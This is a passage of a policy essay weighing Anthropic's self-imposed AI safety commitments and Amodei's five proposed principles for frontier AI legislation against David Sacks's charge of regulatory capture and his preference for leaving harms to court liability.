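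The restriction on loosening should not extend to voluntary promises that go beyond the law. Anthropic would probably have made fewer commitments in 2023 if it had known it could never withdraw them. It would be enough for a company to announce a change publicly, with its reasons, before making it. Anthropic's current rule lets it publish a new version on the day it takes effect, which leaves outsiders no time to object.

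### Amodei's proposals for legislation

Williams and Freund had argued that, if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic ought to be pressing harder for regulation. It has since done so. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* argued that laws requiring only transparency were no longer sufficient. In September Amodei called for companies to slow down, and on 30 November Amodei proposed five principles for legislation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter for investors, summarises most of the details:

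1. Developers would assess the risks of every frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies, or testers they license, would examine the models. The government could block a release or a training run through a defined administrative process.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
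4. A developer would have to wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successor. Amodei suggested 60 to 90 days.
5. A qualified agency would set capability thresholds and stop models that crossed them without matching safeguards. Amodei prefers this to a cap on computing power, because it rewards companies for making models safer.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train. They would also take the most important decisions about tiers away from the companies. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness. He rejects a general halt to AI development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

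Anthropic has adopted its own waiting period, but it lasts only 14 days, between a sixth and a quarter of what Amodei recommends for everyone. He says the company may lengthen it and that even a short delay keeps a new model from starting work on its successor immediately. The gap still illustrates the case for legislation well, because a company worried about its competitors will do less on its own than it thinks is needed.

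### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. His reason was that the requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small, customised models that businesses use (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If compliance cost $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.2% of the revenue of a company that earned $10 billion and 40% of the revenue of one that earned $50 million.

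This argument is strong against applying the full requirements to everyone, but weaker against applying them to a few frontier developers. Anthropic also says in its policy that regulators should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. The drawback of exempting companies by size is that a small developer can release a dangerous model that anyone can download and alter. It would be better to exempt models that are clearly far below the frontier, whoever made them.

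Sacks would instead let the companies set the pace and leave any harm to the courts. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September he told them to slow down if they wanted to, but not to ask for an exemption from competition law or for an approval process that would override product liability. He was right to be wary of the exemption, because rivals that agree to limit their products can also use the agreement to keep prices up or newcomers out. A public agency could set the same limits without giving the companies that power.

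Liability is a broad rule, so it adapts to new dangers without anyone revising a list or tier. From 9 December 2026, the EU will extend strict product liability to standalone software, so victims will not have to prove carelessness. But courts act after the damage, and a catastrophe could cost more than the responsible company owns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, shares Amodei's view that liability and regulation are both necessary. That is the better view for harms on the scale of a pandemic.

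People can distrust the companies without reaching Sacks's conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out in September that Amodei's company was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow, and argued that society should stop entrusting him with so much power. An agency that used Anthropic's evidence but not its draft rules would answer that objection and much of Sacks's.

The companies still decide. On 29 September they signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves, and Congress had passed no new law by early December. Democrats will control both houses from January, but a bill would still need the signature of President Trump, whom Sacks advises.
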